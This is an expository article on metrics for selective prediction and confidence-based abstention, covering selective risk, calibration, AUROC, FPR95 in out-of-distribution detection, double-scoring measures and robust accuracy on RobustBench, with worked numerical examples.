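# Measuring Correctness by Confidence: Evaluation Metrics for Selective Prediction

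## Confidence, abstention and the common measures

Selective prediction lets a machine-learning model withhold an answer. The model gives each answer a confidence score, and if the score is too low, the case goes to a person or a slower check. The idea dates from the 1950s, when C. K. Chow studied how a character-recognition machine should balance errors against rejected characters. It appeals today in medical diagnosis, self-driving cars and other work where a wrong answer is worse than no answer.

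Testing such a system is harder than testing one that always answers, because people act on its confident answers without checking them, and two systems with the same overall accuracy can differ a good deal in how often those answers are wrong. In *Benchmarking decision models against generative large language models on medical multiple-choice questions*, Freyer, Glauert and colleagues (2026) tested 13 "decision models" on 1,273 examination questions. These models pick one of several given options and return a probability for each option. Two of them, Mercury Decide and Clef, answered 85.2% and 84.8% of the questions correctly. Among answers given a probability of at least 0.90, however, Mercury Decide was wrong 7.4% of the time (77 of 1,042) and Clef 3.4% (28 of 832). A hospital that accepted these answers without review would let through nearly three times as many errors with Mercury Decide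 as with Clef, but would have fewer answers left to review (231 against 441).

### The parts of a selective predictor

*Selective Classification for Deep Neural Networks* (Geifman and El-Yaniv, 2017) applied Chow's idea to deep networks, and *Aligning Language Models with Selective Prediction* (2026) applies much the same definitions to language models. A selective predictor consists of a classifier $f$, which produces an answer $f(x)$ for an input $x$; a confidence score $\kappa(x)$ for that answer; and a threshold $\tau$. The system answers if $\kappa(x) \geq \tau$ and abstains otherwise.

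Geifman and El-Yaniv require only that the score rank answers, with higher numbers for those more likely to be right, so it need not be a probability. The usual choice is the largest softmax output. Softmax is the last step in most classifiers, and it turns the raw class scores into positive numbers that add up to one.

Now take $n$ test inputs. Let $e_i = 1$ if the classifier's answer to input $i$ is wrong and 0 if it is right, and let $a_i = 1$ if the system answers and 0 if it abstains. Then

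$$\text{coverage} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_i a_i, \qquad \text{selective risk} = \frac{\sum_i e_i a_i}{\sum_i a_i}.$$

Coverage is the share of all inputs on which the system answers. Selective risk is the share of the given answers that are wrong, and one minus selective risk is selective accuracy. Raising the threshold lowers coverage and, if the score is any good, lowers selective risk too. In one of Geifman and El-Yaniv's experiments, a network that sorted small photographs into ten classes was wrong about 6.5% of the time when it answered everything, and just under 1% of the time when it answered on 79% of the images. (A plot of selective risk against coverage, over all thresholds, is the risk-coverage curve.)

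An input with $e_i = 1$ and $a_i = 1$ is a silent failure: a wrong answer that the system gives instead of abstaining. Traub, Bungert and colleagues (2024), in *Overcoming Common Flaws in the Evaluation of Selective Classification Systems*, count silent failures against all inputs, including those on which the system abstained, and call the result generalized risk:

$$\text{generalized risk} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_i e_i a_i = \text{coverage} \times \text{selective risk}.$$

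A patient whose scan the system has just accepted will care about selective risk, the chance that an answer is wrong given that the system gave one. Someone deciding whether to install the system may care more about generalized risk, the share of all patients who will get an unnoticed wrong answer. At 0.90, generalized risk is 6.0% for Mercury Decide and 2.2% for Clef.

### Model A and Model B

In an invented example for comparing the measures, two models give ten answers each, with the same ten confidences, and each makes two errors.

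| Confidence | 0.99 | 0.95 | 0.90 | 0.85 | 0.80 | 0.75 | 0.70 | 0.65 | 0.60 | 0.55 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | wrong | right | right | right | right | right | right | right | right | wrong |
| Model B | right | right | right | right | wrong | wrong | right | right | right | right |

Both models have an accuracy of 0.8. With the threshold at 0.90, each answers three times, a coverage of 0.3. Model A is right on two of the three, so its selective risk is 1/3 and its generalized risk is 0.1. Model B is right on all three, so both of its risks are zero. Unlike Mercury Decide and Clef, the two models have equal coverage at every threshold, because their confidences are identical. Their risks differ only because their errors occur at different confidence levels.

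Which model to prefer depends on the threshold someone plans to use. Model B has the lower selective risk at any threshold above 0.80 that leaves some answers, but Model A has the lower risk from 0.75 down to 0.60. At 0.75, for example, each model answers six times, and Model A makes one error while Model B makes two.

### Calibration

A confidence score is calibrated when stated confidence agrees with the observed frequency of being right, so that of all answers given with confidence 0.8, 80% are right:

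$$P(\text{right} \mid \kappa = c) = c \quad \text{for every } c.$$

Researchers usually measure calibration on a finite test set with the expected calibration error (ECE). They sort the answers into bins by confidence, take the gap in each bin between the mean confidence and the share of right answers, and average the gaps, weighting each bin by its size. Two models with similar confidence can have very different gaps. In Freyer and colleagues' test, the decision model Jev gave 877 answers a probability of at least 0.90, with a mean of 0.982, and 98.3% of them were right. Solar Decide gave 1,017 answers a probability of at least 0.90, with a mean of 0.979, but only 89.2% were right.

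Models A and B both have a mean confidence of 0.774 against an accuracy of 0.8, which looks fine for either. On the three most confident answers the mean is about 0.95, while the share right is 0.67 for A and 1.0 for B. (Three answers are of course far too few to establish anyone's calibration; the example is only there for the arithmetic.)

Good calibration doesn't guarantee that abstaining will help. Galil, Dabbah and El-Yaniv (2023), in *What Can We Learn From The Selective Prediction And Uncertainty Estimation Performance*, imagine two classifiers that forecast share prices. The first is right 95% of the time and gives every forecast a confidence of 0.95. It is perfectly calibrated, but no threshold can separate its errors from its correct forecasts. The second is right only 40% of the time, but gives 0.6 to every correct forecast and 0.4 to every wrong one. Its ECE is a very poor 0.4,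 yet an investor who sets the threshold at 0.5 will never act on a wrong forecast.

### Accuracy, the ROC curve and AUROC

Accuracy is the share of right answers when the system answers everything, $1 - \frac{1}{n}\sum_i e_i$. It doesn't depend on confidence, so it can mislead anyone choosing a model for selective use. Among the 523 image classifiers that Galil and colleagues compared, EfficientNet-V2-XL had a higher accuracy than ViT-B/32-SAM, but its selective accuracy did not exceed 95% at any coverage. ViT-B/32-SAM exceeded 95% at every coverage below one half.

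What EfficientNet-V2-XL lacked was a good ranking of its own answers, and the standard tool for measuring a ranking is the receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve. For each threshold it needs two shares:

$$\text{TPR}(\tau) = \frac{\text{right answers accepted}}{\text{all right answers}}, \qquad \text{FPR}(\tau) = \frac{\text{wrong answers accepted}}{\text{all wrong answers}}.$$

TPR and FPR stand for true and false positive rate. As the threshold falls from the highest confidence to the lowest, the points (FPR, TPR) trace a curve from (0, 0) to (1, 1). The area under this curve is called AUROC. If every right answer has higher confidence than every wrong one, the curve goes straight up to (0, 1) and then across to (1, 1), so AUROC is 1. If the confidences are random, the curve follows the diagonal and AUROC is 0.5.

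The area has a handy reading as a probability, which Hendrycks and Gimpel (2016), in *A Baseline for Detecting Misclassified and Out-of-Distribution Examples in Neural Networks*, used when they set up error detection as a benchmark task. It is the chance that a randomly chosen right answer has a higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counting one half:

$$\text{failure AUROC} = P(\kappa_{\text{right}} > \kappa_{\text{wrong}}) + \tfrac{1}{2}P(\kappa_{\text{right}} = \kappa_{\text{wrong}}).$$

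Models A and B each have eight right answers and two wrong ones, which make 16 pairs of one right and one wrong answer. Model A's error at 0.99 ranks above all eight right answers and its error at 0.55 ranks below all eight, so the right answer has the higher confidence in 8 of the 16 pairs. Each of Model B's errors has four right answers above it and four below, which also gives 8 of 16. Both models therefore have a failure AUROC of 0.5, the value for random confidences. Model A's curve runs along the bottom before it climbs, while Model B's climbs halfway first, but the areas under them are equal. Mercury Decide and Clef tied in the same way, at 0.865 each.

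Failure AUROC also does not measure how many errors a model makes. Suppose Model B also got its least confident answer, at 0.55, wrong. Its accuracy would drop to 0.7, but its failure AUROC would rise from 0.5 to 0.71, because 15 of the 21 pairs would now be in the right order. Jaeger, Lüth and colleagues (2022) warned in *A Call to Reflect on Evaluation Practices for Failure Detection* that this can distort comparisons between confidence methods. A method that changes how the classifier is trained may add errors that are easy to detect, and then score higher because it detects them.

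### Why rescaling leaves AUROC unchanged

AUROC depends on the confidence scores only through their order. Suppose we replace every confidence $\kappa$ with $\varphi(\kappa)$, where $\varphi$ is any strictly increasing function. Since $\kappa(x) > \kappa(y)$ exactly when $\varphi(\kappa(x)) > \varphi(\kappa(y))$, each pair of a right and a wrong answer keeps its order, and ties remain ties. The pair count and the area under the curve therefore stay the same.

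If we apply $\varphi(c) = 0.9 + c/10$ to Models A and B, their confidences run from 0.955 to 0.999 and the failure AUROC is still 0.5. But at a threshold of 0.90, both models now answer all ten times, with a selective risk of 0.2. The confidences of real models can also be badly off in scale. In *Decision and System One models in rheumatology* (2026), a benchmark of specialist medical questions, Microsoft-Decision-1 had a respectable failure AUROC of 0.811 but was markedly overconfident, with an ECE of 0.331.

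This insensitivity to scale doesn't matter if the operator uses test data to pick a threshold that gives a chosen coverage. Rabanser and Papernot (2025) point out in *What Does It Take to Build a Performant Selective Classifier?* that order-preserving recalibration doesn't change which answers are accepted at each coverage, so selective accuracy stays the same. But if the operator reads a confidence of 0.90 as a probability and sets the threshold there, the scale affects which answers are accepted.

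At a fixed confidence threshold, a model can look more accurate because it answers fewer questions. *Jev in Medicine* (Madrid-García and Merino-Barbancho, 2026) compared Jev with OpenAI's language model GPT-6 Sol on 1,373 examination questions. At a threshold of 0.9, 93.4% of Jev's accepted answers were right, against 85.9% of GPT-6 Sol's, but Jev had answered 53% of the questions and GPT-6 Sol 93%. When each model answered about half the questions, accuracy was nearly the same, at 93.9% for Jev and 94.2% for GPT-6 Sol. Different coverage may also explain some of the gap between Mercury Decide and Clef, which had coverages of 82% and 65% at a threshold of 0.90. Studies can avoid this problem by fixing the coverage instead of the threshold, as *ShiftGuard* (2026), a study of image classification, does when it reports selective risk at coverages of 50%, 70%, 80% and 90%.

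Temperature scaling, a popular recalibration method, divides the classifier's raw scores by a constant before the softmax. With three or more classes, this can change the confidence ranking of some inputs. For example, an input with raw scores 0, −1 and −20 has a top softmax output of 0.73, while one with raw scores 0, −1.5 and −1.5 has a top output of 0.69. Dividing the raw scores by 0.5 changes these outputs to 0.88 and 0.91, so the second input now ranks first. Galil and colleagues found that temperature scaling mostly raised failure AUROC. In Rabanser and Papernot's experiments, it improved calibration but left selective performance largely unchanged.

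### Wrong answers and unfamiliar inputs

Researchers also use AUROC to measure out-of-distribution detection, and the shared name causes confusion. Hendrycks and Gimpel describe two problems. The first is to detect whether the classifier's answer is wrong, which failure AUROC measures. The second is to detect whether an input comes from a different distribution than the training data. The AUROC for this second problem is the probability that a randomly chosen input from the training distribution gets a higher confidence than a randomly chosen input from a different one, regardless of whether the classifier's answers are right.

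The two numbers can differ widely for a single system. Hendrycks and Gimpel trained a program on *Wall Street Journal* text to label words as nouns, verbs and so on. Its confidence separated right labels from wrong ones with an AUROC of 96%, but it separated newspaper text from weblogs with an AUROC of 61%, not far above chance. They note that the weblogs were unusually close in style to the training text.

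Jaeger and colleagues trace the difference to the label the score has to predict, which is "failure" in one task and "outlier" in the other. In their example, a classifier tells apes from bears. An ape of a breed missing from the training data may count as an outlier, but the classifier can still label it correctly. A familiar kind of bear that the classifier mistakes for an ape is a failure but not an outlier. A score that predicts the outlier label well will reject the ape and keep the bear, which is the opposite of what a user wants.

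### Three meanings of "failure rate"

"Failure rate" is a looser term still. Depending on the field, it can refer to any of these:

| Measure | What it counts | Out of what |
|---|---|---|
| FPR95 | unfamiliar inputs that the system accepts, with the threshold set to accept 95% of familiar ones | all unfamiliar inputs |
| Error under attack | inputs that the classifier gets wrong under the worst allowed perturbation that an attack finds | all inputs tested |
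| Selective risk at a threshold | wrong answers that the system gives | all answers that the system gives |

FPR95 uses a threshold but does not measure whether an answer is right. Error under attack, which is one minus robust accuracy, measures correctness, but in its plain form it includes neither a confidence score nor abstention. Selective risk accounts for both correctness and the decision to answer.

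A percentage of "confident failures" is ambiguous unless its denominator is given. In Madrid-García and Merino-Barbancho's comparison, Jev made 48 errors at a probability of 0.9 or more. These were 13.9% of all its errors (the FPR of the failure ROC curve), 6.6% of the answers it gave at that threshold (selective risk) and 3.5% of all the questions (generalized risk). GPT-6 Sol made 180 such errors, and its corresponding figures were 75.9%, 14.1% and 13.1%.

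*Trust, or Don't Predict* (Shahnazari, Ayyoubzadeh et al., 2025) proposes a confidence-weighted score. It argues that research on out-of-distribution detection, adversarial robustness and domain shift relies mostly on AUROC or failure rates, and that these do not properly measure whether a model achieves selective accuracy or safety. The paper makes this point in passing and does not go through the measures each field reports, so the claim has to be checked field by field. Out-of-distribution detection, where AUROC and FPR95 are the usual measures, is the natural place to begin.

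## Out-of-distribution detection: AUROC and the false positive rate

A classifier trained on ten kinds of object assigns every picture to one of the ten, even a picture of something else, and sometimes does so with high confidence. Hendrycks and Gimpel fed random noise to a network trained to read handwritten digits, and it gave its chosen digit an average probability of 91%.

Out-of-distribution detection aims to catch inputs unlike a model's training data before anyone acts on the model's answers. *Out-of-Distribution Detection*, a survey by Lu, Wang and colleagues (2024), describes the goal as rejecting inputs from outside the training classes while still classifying the others accurately. The usual metrics, AUROC and FPR95, measure how well the inputs are rejected but not how accurately the others are classified.

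### The standard protocol

A typical test uses a data set of familiar images, from classes the classifier has learned, and a data set of unfamiliar images, from classes it has never seen. For example, if the familiar set is CIFAR-10 (small photographs in ten classes), the unfamiliar set might be photographs of house numbers. A detector gives every image a score, which should be higher for familiar images. The simplest score, known as the softmax baseline, is the classifier's largest softmax output.

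Hendrycks and Gimpel compared the two groups of scores by AUROC because it requires no threshold, and because accuracy is misleading when one group is much larger than the other. They also reported the area under the precision-recall curve (AUPR). Precision is the share of flagged images that belong to the target group, and recall is the share of the target group that the detector flags. A random detector's AUPR roughly equals the target group's share of the test set, so AUPR depends on the mix of images and on which group is the target. In one of their tests, where familiar digits made up 20% of the images, the same scores gave an AUROC of 91%, but an AUPR of 76% for finding familiar images and 98% for finding unfamiliar ones.

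Liang, Li and Srikant (2017), in *Enhancing the Reliability of Out-of-Distribution Image Detection in Neural Networks*, also reported FPR95, the share of unfamiliar images accepted at the 95% threshold. Their method, ODIN, applies temperature scaling with a large constant. It also alters each image slightly to raise its top softmax output, which tends to raise the scores of familiar images more. With a network trained on CIFAR-10 and unfamiliar images cropped from Tiny-ImageNet, ODIN cut FPR95 from the baseline's 34.7% to 4.3%. AUROC had less room to improve and rose from 95.3% to 99.1%. The measures don't always improve together. On a different network, ODIN cut FPR95 from 45.6% to 25.5%, but the AUPR for familiar images fell from 89.7% to 89.0%.

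*Semantically Coherent Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Yang, Wang and colleagues, 2021) showed that FPR95 can depend heavily on which images are counted as unfamiliar. It compared three detectors, again with CIFAR-10 as the familiar set and Tiny-ImageNet as the unfamiliar one, and found an FPR95 between 0.01% and 1.56%. But Tiny-ImageNet contains Chihuahuas and golden retrievers, and CIFAR-10 has a class for dogs. When Yang and colleagues counted 1,207 such images, out of 10,000, as familiar, FPR95 rose to between 50.6% and 68.6%.

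Judging by the size of the jump, the detectors had probably learned to recognize the source of an image more than its content. The familiar set now had 11,207 images, including 1,207 from Tiny-ImageNet, so a threshold that accepts 95% of the set can reject at most 560 images and must accept at least 647 of those from Tiny-ImageNet. A detector that separated the two data sets perfectly but ranked the images within Tiny-ImageNet at random would therefore also accept about 54% of the unfamiliar images. Two of the three detectors had rates close to this.

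### Silent failures at the same FPR95

Even with clean data sets, FPR95 does not determine how many wrong answers a system gives. Suppose a classifier with an accuracy of 80% is given 1,000 familiar and 1,000 unfamiliar images, and its detector has an FPR95 of 10%. The system accepts 950 familiar images and 100 unfamiliar ones. All 100 answers on unfamiliar images are wrong. The classifier also gets 200 familiar images wrong, and how many of those the system accepts depends on which 50 familiar images the detector rejects. Suppose Detector 1 rejects 50 that the classifier got wrong, and Detector 2 rejects 50 that the classifier got right.

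| | Detector 1 | Detector 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Familiar images accepted, answer right | 800 | 750 |
| Familiar images accepted, answer wrong | 150 | 200 |
| Unfamiliar images accepted | 100 | 100 |
| Silent failures | 250 of 1,050 answers | 300 of 1,050 answers |
| Selective risk | 23.8% | 28.6% |
| Generalized risk | 12.5% | 15.0% |
| FPR95 | 10% | 10% |

Even an FPR95 of zero would leave between 150 and 200 silent failures among 950 answers, because the detector must accept 95% of familiar images and the classifier is right on only 80% of familiar images. A real example is one of Liang and colleagues' networks, which was trained on CIFAR-100 and misclassified 22.4% of familiar test images. ODIN gave it an FPR95 of 0.5% against random noise. But even if every familiar image that ODIN rejected was misclassified, the network was wrong on more than 18% of the familiar images that ODIN accepted.

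FPR95 also doesn't depend on the number of unfamiliar images. If the system in the example received 100 of them instead of 1,000, it would accept 10, and selective risk would fall to 16.7% with Detector 1 and 21.9% with Detector 2.

Models A and B also have the same AUROC and FPR95, because neither metric depends on which answers are wrong. Suppose each model receives five unfamiliar inputs and assigns them confidences of 0.88, 0.62, 0.52, 0.50 and 0.45. With only ten familiar inputs, accepting at least 95% means accepting all ten, so the threshold is 0.55 and FPR95 is 2/5. Of the 50 pairs of a familiar and an unfamiliar input, the familiar one has the higher confidence in 41, so AUROC is 0.82. At a threshold of 0.90, neither model accepts any unfamiliar inputs, but selective risk is still 1/3 for A and zero for B.

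So the complaint in *Trust, or Don't Predict* is fair as far as AUROC and FPR95 go: neither measures selective accuracy.

### The case for testing detection alone

The protocol has lasted for decent reasons. A label from a known class cannot be right for an image from an unknown class, so every unfamiliar image the system accepts is a silent failure, and we can count it as one without checking the label. FPR95 therefore counts real failures, though not all of them.

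Liang and colleagues argue that classifying the accepted images is a separate job. Once ODIN accepts an image, the original network classifies the unaltered version, so its predictions don't change. Researchers can then improve a detector without retraining the classifier, and compare detectors without first agreeing on how many unfamiliar images a system will meet. The two kinds of rejection may also call for different responses. For example, a scan showing a disease missing from the training data calls for a different response from a blurry scan of a common disease.

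One cannot calculate selective risk afterwards from accuracy and FPR95 alone. In the worked example both numbers are known, but selective risk could be anything from 23.8% to 28.6%. If the detector rejected familiar images independently of whether the classifier was right, one could estimate the number of silent failures (290). But many detectors reject errors more often than right answers, and the protocol penalizes them for it.

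In *Rethinking Out-of-Distribution Detection From a Human-Centric Perspective*, Zhu, Chen and colleagues (2022) show that which of two detectors looks better can depend on whether misclassified images count as familiar. The softmax baseline tends to give misclassified familiar images low scores, so to accept 95% of all familiar images, it needs a threshold low enough to accept many of these, along with unfamiliar ones. On ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 classes, the baseline's FPR95 was 27.54% worse than that of GradNorm, a detector based on the network's gradients. When Zhu and colleagues counted only correctly classified images as familiar, the baseline's FPR95 was 16.55% better than GradNorm's. Both comparisons used the same classifier and the same two scores.

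### FD-Shifts

Jaeger and colleagues also object that researchers in out-of-distribution detection often promise to catch a classifier's failures but then test for outliers instead. The tests cover only images from new classes, although classifiers also fail on altered images of classes they were trained on. Researchers in neighboring fields want to catch the same failures but use other measures, and methods from different fields are seldom compared. Jaeger and colleagues name three closely related methods that nobody had tested against each other.

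The FD-Shifts benchmark compares the methods on six families of data, including wildlife photographs, tissue images and house numbers, and with two types of classifier: a convolutional network and a vision transformer. It evaluates each method on ordinary test images and, depending on the data, also on corrupted images, unseen varieties of known classes, and new classes that are either close to the training classes or very far from them. The score is AURC, which is essentially the average selective risk over all coverages.

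No method from the literature beat the softmax baselines across the whole range. Methods designed for out-of-distribution detection performed best on new classes far from the training data, but they lost most of that advantage on new classes close to it. The table gives the vision transformer's AURC, multiplied by 1,000, for the softmax baseline and for the Mahalanobis distance, which measures how far an image's internal features are from those of the training classes. Lower AURC is better.

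| Training data | Test | Softmax baseline | Mahalanobis distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| House numbers | Photographs from CIFAR-10 | 52.7 | 48.8 |
| House numbers | Digits left out of training | 147 | 124 |
| Wildlife photographs | Species left out of training | 267 | 360 |
| Wildlife photographs | Ordinary test images | 86.1 | 188 |
| CIFAR-10 | Corrupted images | 9.77 | 16.0 |

Earlier papers may have underestimated the baseline. In standard 32-bit arithmetic, many high softmax outputs round to exactly 1, so those images can no longer be ranked against each other. For the vision transformer on CIFAR-10, this lowered failure AUROC from 94.9% to 85.9%. Jaeger and colleagues avoided the problem by computing in 64 bits.

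FD-Shifts keeps part of the old protocol, however. Before scoring new classes, Jaeger and colleagues remove the familiar images that the classifier got wrong, so that the result mainly reflects the new classes. In the worked example, they would drop 200 images and test on the other 1,800. The score no longer rewards a method for keeping errors, but it doesn't reward rejecting them either. So the new-class results don't show how well a system would do when it has to handle both ordinary errors and unfamiliar images.

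### Measures that count right answers

The correct classification rate at a fixed false positive rate, which Yang and colleagues report next to FPR95, also accounts for the classifier's accuracy. The evaluator sets the threshold so that the system accepts a chosen share of unfamiliar images, say 1%, then measures the share of all familiar images that the system both accepts and labels correctly. In the worked example, at a false positive rate of 10%, the correct classification rate is 80% with Detector 1 and 75% with Detector 2.

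Comparing methods by the share of familiar images they classify correctly at a fixed false positive rate can give quite different results from comparing them by FPR95. Yang and colleagues tested an energy score, computed from the raw class scores, and outlier exposure, which trains the network on extra images to be less confident about things it doesn't know. On CIFAR-10, the two methods had almost the same FPR95, at 50.0% and 50.5%. When each could accept only 1% of unfamiliar images, the system with the energy score correctly labeled 9.1% of familiar images and the one with outlier exposure 33.9%. On CIFAR-100, Yang and colleagues' own method had the best FPR95 of the five they tested, but ranked second to last on correct classifications at a false positive rate of 10%.

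But the correct classification rate leaves out wrong answers on familiar images. A detector that rejected the same 50 right answers as Detector 2, but also rejected all 200 misclassified images, would have the same rate of 75%. Yet only 100 of its 850 answers would be silent failures, compared with 300 of 1,050 for Detector 2.

Zhu and colleagues count both kinds of mistake. Their human-centric evaluation requires a detector to keep every image that the classifier gets right and reject every image that it gets wrong, whatever the image's source. The threshold is the one that accepts 95% or 99% of correctly classified training images, and the detection error rate is

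$$\text{DER} = \frac{\text{right answers rejected} + \text{wrong answers accepted}}{\text{all inputs}}.$$

Given the acceptances in the worked example, DER would be 12.5% for Detector 1 and 17.5% for Detector 2. Zhu and colleagues tested nine detectors on 45 classifiers and eight test sets, and found none that consistently beat the softmax baseline by much. On the classifier VGG19, for example, the baseline had an average DER of 31.8% at the 99% threshold, compared with 33.7% for a newer method, ReAct. At the 95% threshold, ReAct did slightly better, with 21.2% compared with the baseline's 21.8%.

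DER gives a needless rejection the same weight as a silent failure, which few hospitals would accept. It also depends on the mix of images. If a test set contains only unknown classes, as four of the eight did, there are no correct answers to reject, so DER equals the false positive rate at that threshold.

### Two scores and two thresholds

All of these measures assume that a single score has to find both errors and unfamiliar images. Li, Sha and colleagues (2026), in *From Misclassifications to Outliers*, give each job its own score. The system accepts an input only if $s_{\text{OOD}}$, which should be high for familiar inputs, and $s_{\text{ID}}$, which should be high for right answers, both reach their thresholds. Let $T$ be the number of accepted familiar inputs with right answers, $A$ the number of all accepted inputs and $N$ the number of familiar inputs. Precision is then $T/A$, which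 is selective accuracy on the mixed test set, and recall is $T/N$, the correct classification rate again. DS-F1, where DS stands for double scoring, is the best balance of the two over all pairs of thresholds:

$$\text{DS-F1} = \max_{\tau_{\text{OOD}},\,\tau_{\text{ID}}} \frac{2T}{A + N}.$$

At the thresholds of the worked example, the fraction is 0.78 for Detector 1 and 0.73 for Detector 2. (Because $N$ includes images that the classifier gets wrong, a classifier with 80% accuracy can never score more than 0.89.)

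DS-F1 also separates Models A and B, though perhaps not in the way one would like. With confidence as both scores and the same five unfamiliar inputs as before, Model A's best DS-F1 is 16/21, or 0.76, at a threshold of 0.60, and Model B's is 16/22, or 0.73, at 0.55. Model A scores higher because its second error is its least confident answer, which can be rejected without rejecting any correct ones, and because its error at 0.99 counts no more than any other.

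DS-AURC summarizes performance across all thresholds instead of only at the best point. Li and colleagues define coverage as the share of *familiar* inputs that the system accepts, and their selective risk counts every accepted unfamiliar input as an error. Many pairs of thresholds can give the same coverage with different risks, so DS-AURC is the area under the curve of the lowest risk at each coverage.

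In the main experiments the softmax output was always $s_{\text{ID}}$, and various detectors supplied $s_{\text{OOD}}$. The table compares softmax in both roles with the best result from any detector, for unfamiliar images that are near to the training data or far from it. (DS-F1 is multiplied by 100 and DS-AURC by 1,000.)

| Familiar data | Unfamiliar data | DS-F1, softmax twice | DS-F1, best detector | DS-AURC, softmax twice | DS-AURC, best detector |
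|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-100 | near | 67.4 | 67.7 | 202.4 | 196.5 |
| CIFAR-100 | far | 57.0 | 59.2 | 367.6 | 313.1 |
| ImageNet | near | 70.6 | 70.7 | 241.4 | 226.2 |
| ImageNet | far | 79.1 | 79.6 | 98.1 | 77.3 |

Adding a second score lowered DS-AURC by 15% to 21% on far images, but by only 3% to 6% on near ones. Jaeger and colleagues had found much the same pattern four years earlier. A score that performs poorly alone can still be useful when combined with another. On CIFAR-100 with far images, the detector Gram alone had an AURC of 548.6, much worse than the softmax baseline's 368.1, but combining it with softmax gave the best DS-AURC in that setting, 313.1.

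On CIFAR-100, better training helped at least as much as adding a second score. Li and colleagues' training recipe, SURE+, raised accuracy from 77.3% to 81.7%. With softmax as both scores, it lowered DS-AURC to 173.5 on near images and 314.0 on far ones. On near images, that is a much larger gain than any second score gave the ordinary network.

### Is DS-AURC optimistic?

Li and colleagues prove that DS-AURC is never higher than AURC with one of the two thresholds fixed, and that DS-F1 is never lower than the corresponding F1. This is because a search over pairs of thresholds includes every option in a search over one of them. An improvement in either measure therefore doesn't show by itself that the second score provides useful information, and Li and colleagues themselves call DS-AURC an "optimistic bound".

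Using softmax for both scores partly shows how optimistic the calculation is. Two thresholds on the same score accept exactly what the higher one would accept alone, so adding the second cannot bring a real improvement. On CIFAR-100 with near out-of-distribution images, the reported figure still fell slightly, from 202.59 to 202.38, because the calculation groups similar coverages into bins and keeps the lowest risk in each bin.

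With two different scores, the evaluator can choose from many more pairs of thresholds, so a low selective risk is more likely to arise by chance. For example, when Model A is tested without unfamiliar inputs at a coverage of 0.1, a single threshold accepts only the answer scored 0.99, which is wrong, so selective risk is 1. If the evaluator adds a second score made of random numbers, they can set the first threshold at 0.60, which leaves nine answers, and set the second to keep only the answer with the highest random number. Eight of the nine answers are right, so this pair gives a selective risk of zero in eight cases out of nine, even though the random numbers contain no information. With thousands of test images the effect of chance would be much smaller, but the minimum selective risk over all pairs would still be biased downward.

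Li and colleagues ran one experiment that helps show how large the problem is, though only for DS-F1. They chose thresholds for softmax and ReAct on validation data, with CIFAR-100 as the familiar set and CIFAR-10 as the unfamiliar one, then tested on CIFAR-100 and handwritten digits.

| Score used | F1 on test data, thresholds from validation data | F1 on test data, best thresholds in hindsight |
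|---|---|---|
| Softmax only | 24.4 | 27.2 |
| ReAct only | 24.9 | 30.3 |
| Both | 26.0 | 31.9 |

Choosing thresholds in hindsight raised the result for the two scores together by 5.9 points, more than for either score alone. The combination beat the better single score by 1.6 points in hindsight and by 1.1 points with thresholds fixed beforehand. In this experiment, then, most of the gain from the second score was real, but the hindsight result for the combination was much too high. Not all of the 5.9 points is luck, because the unfamiliar images also changed from photographs in the validation data to digits in the test data. With both scores, the best softmax threshold fell from 0.927 on the validation data to 0.371 on the test data.

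DS-AURC involves the same kind of choice at every coverage, so it too gives an optimistic forecast of how a system will perform in use, where an operator has to fix the pair of thresholds before the images arrive. A fairer version would choose one pair for each coverage on validation data and measure the risk on fresh test data, preferably with unfamiliar images from several sources. Adding a useless second score could then make the result worse.

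## Adversarial robustness: failure rates with and without rejection

Adversarial robustness tests measure how a classifier handles inputs that an attacker has designed to make it fail, whereas the strange inputs in out-of-distribution tests arrive by chance. An adversarial example is an input altered slightly so that the classifier gets it wrong. The perturbation budget, $\epsilon$, limits how much the attacker may change the input. In the usual test on CIFAR-10, the attacker may change each color value of each pixel by at most 8 on a scale of 0 to 255 (written 8/255), which should be too little to change what the picture shows.

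### Robust accuracy and attack success rate

Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues (2020), in *RobustBench*, define robust accuracy as the share of inputs that the classifier labels correctly under every allowed perturbation:

$$\text{robust accuracy} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_i \min_{\|\delta\| \leq \epsilon} \mathbf{1}[f(x_i + \delta) = y_i].$$

Here $\delta$ is the perturbation, $y_i$ is the correct label, and $\mathbf{1}[\cdot]$ is 1 if the statement in brackets is true and 0 if not. An image counts as a failure if any perturbation within the budget causes the classifier to mislabel it. This includes images the classifier mislabels without any change, since a perturbation of zero is within the budget.

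Attack success rate is usually the share of originally correct answers that the attack turns into errors, so it leaves out images the model already got wrong. Robust accuracy then equals clean accuracy times one minus the attack success rate. In April 2026, the top model on RobustBench's CIFAR-10 leaderboard classified 93.68% of clean images and 73.71% of attacked images correctly, so the attack success rate was 21.3%.

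Robust models tend to be less accurate on clean inputs, and robust accuracy doesn't measure this loss. *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) compared the 186 models on RobustBench with ordinarily trained models of the same or a similar design. Among the robust models evaluated against the standard attacks that limit the change to each pixel, clean accuracy was lower by an average of 7.6 percentage points on CIFAR-10, 17.5 on CIFAR-100 and 8.5 on ImageNet.

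### The figure depends on the attack

Researchers can't check how a large network responds to every perturbation of an image, so they run attacks and count the images it still classifies correctly. A failed attack doesn't prove that no harmful perturbation exists, so measured robust accuracy is an upper bound on the true value. A weak attack can make a vulnerable model look robust. Certified methods prove a lower bound, but Croce and colleagues note that it is often far below the true value.

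RobustBench is designed to keep the upper bound on robust accuracy as tight as reasonably possible. Its standard test, AutoAttack, runs four different attacks, each on the images that the earlier ones failed to break. The benchmark excludes models that have zero gradients, use randomness, or solve an optimization problem for each input, because these tend to block standard attacks without being more robust. Results that look unreliable are flagged, and outsiders are invited to design attacks for particular models. A separate column gives the lowest robust accuracy anyone has found for each model.

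That column changes the ranking. The MeanSparse model scores 75.28% under AutoAttack, which would put it first on CIFAR-10, and Bunzel calls it the most robust model there. But an attack adapted to its design lowered its accuracy to 73.10%, so RobustBench ranks it second. On RobustBench's CIFAR-100 leaderboard, another version of MeanSparse fell from 44.78% to 42.25% and also lost first place. The choice of test images has a small effect too. *Sensitivity as a Double-Edged Sword* (2026) used a quarter of them to save computing time and got accuracies about 0.5% above the leaderboard's.

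### Letting the model reject

Plain robust accuracy treats an error made with 51% confidence the same as one made with 99%. Suppose two classifiers each misclassify 40 of 100 attacked images, the first always with 51% confidence and the second always with 99%. Both have a robust accuracy of 60%. But if both abstained below 90% confidence, the first would give none of its wrong answers and the second would give all 40. Abstaining also earns no credit on RobustBench, because models there have to name a class.

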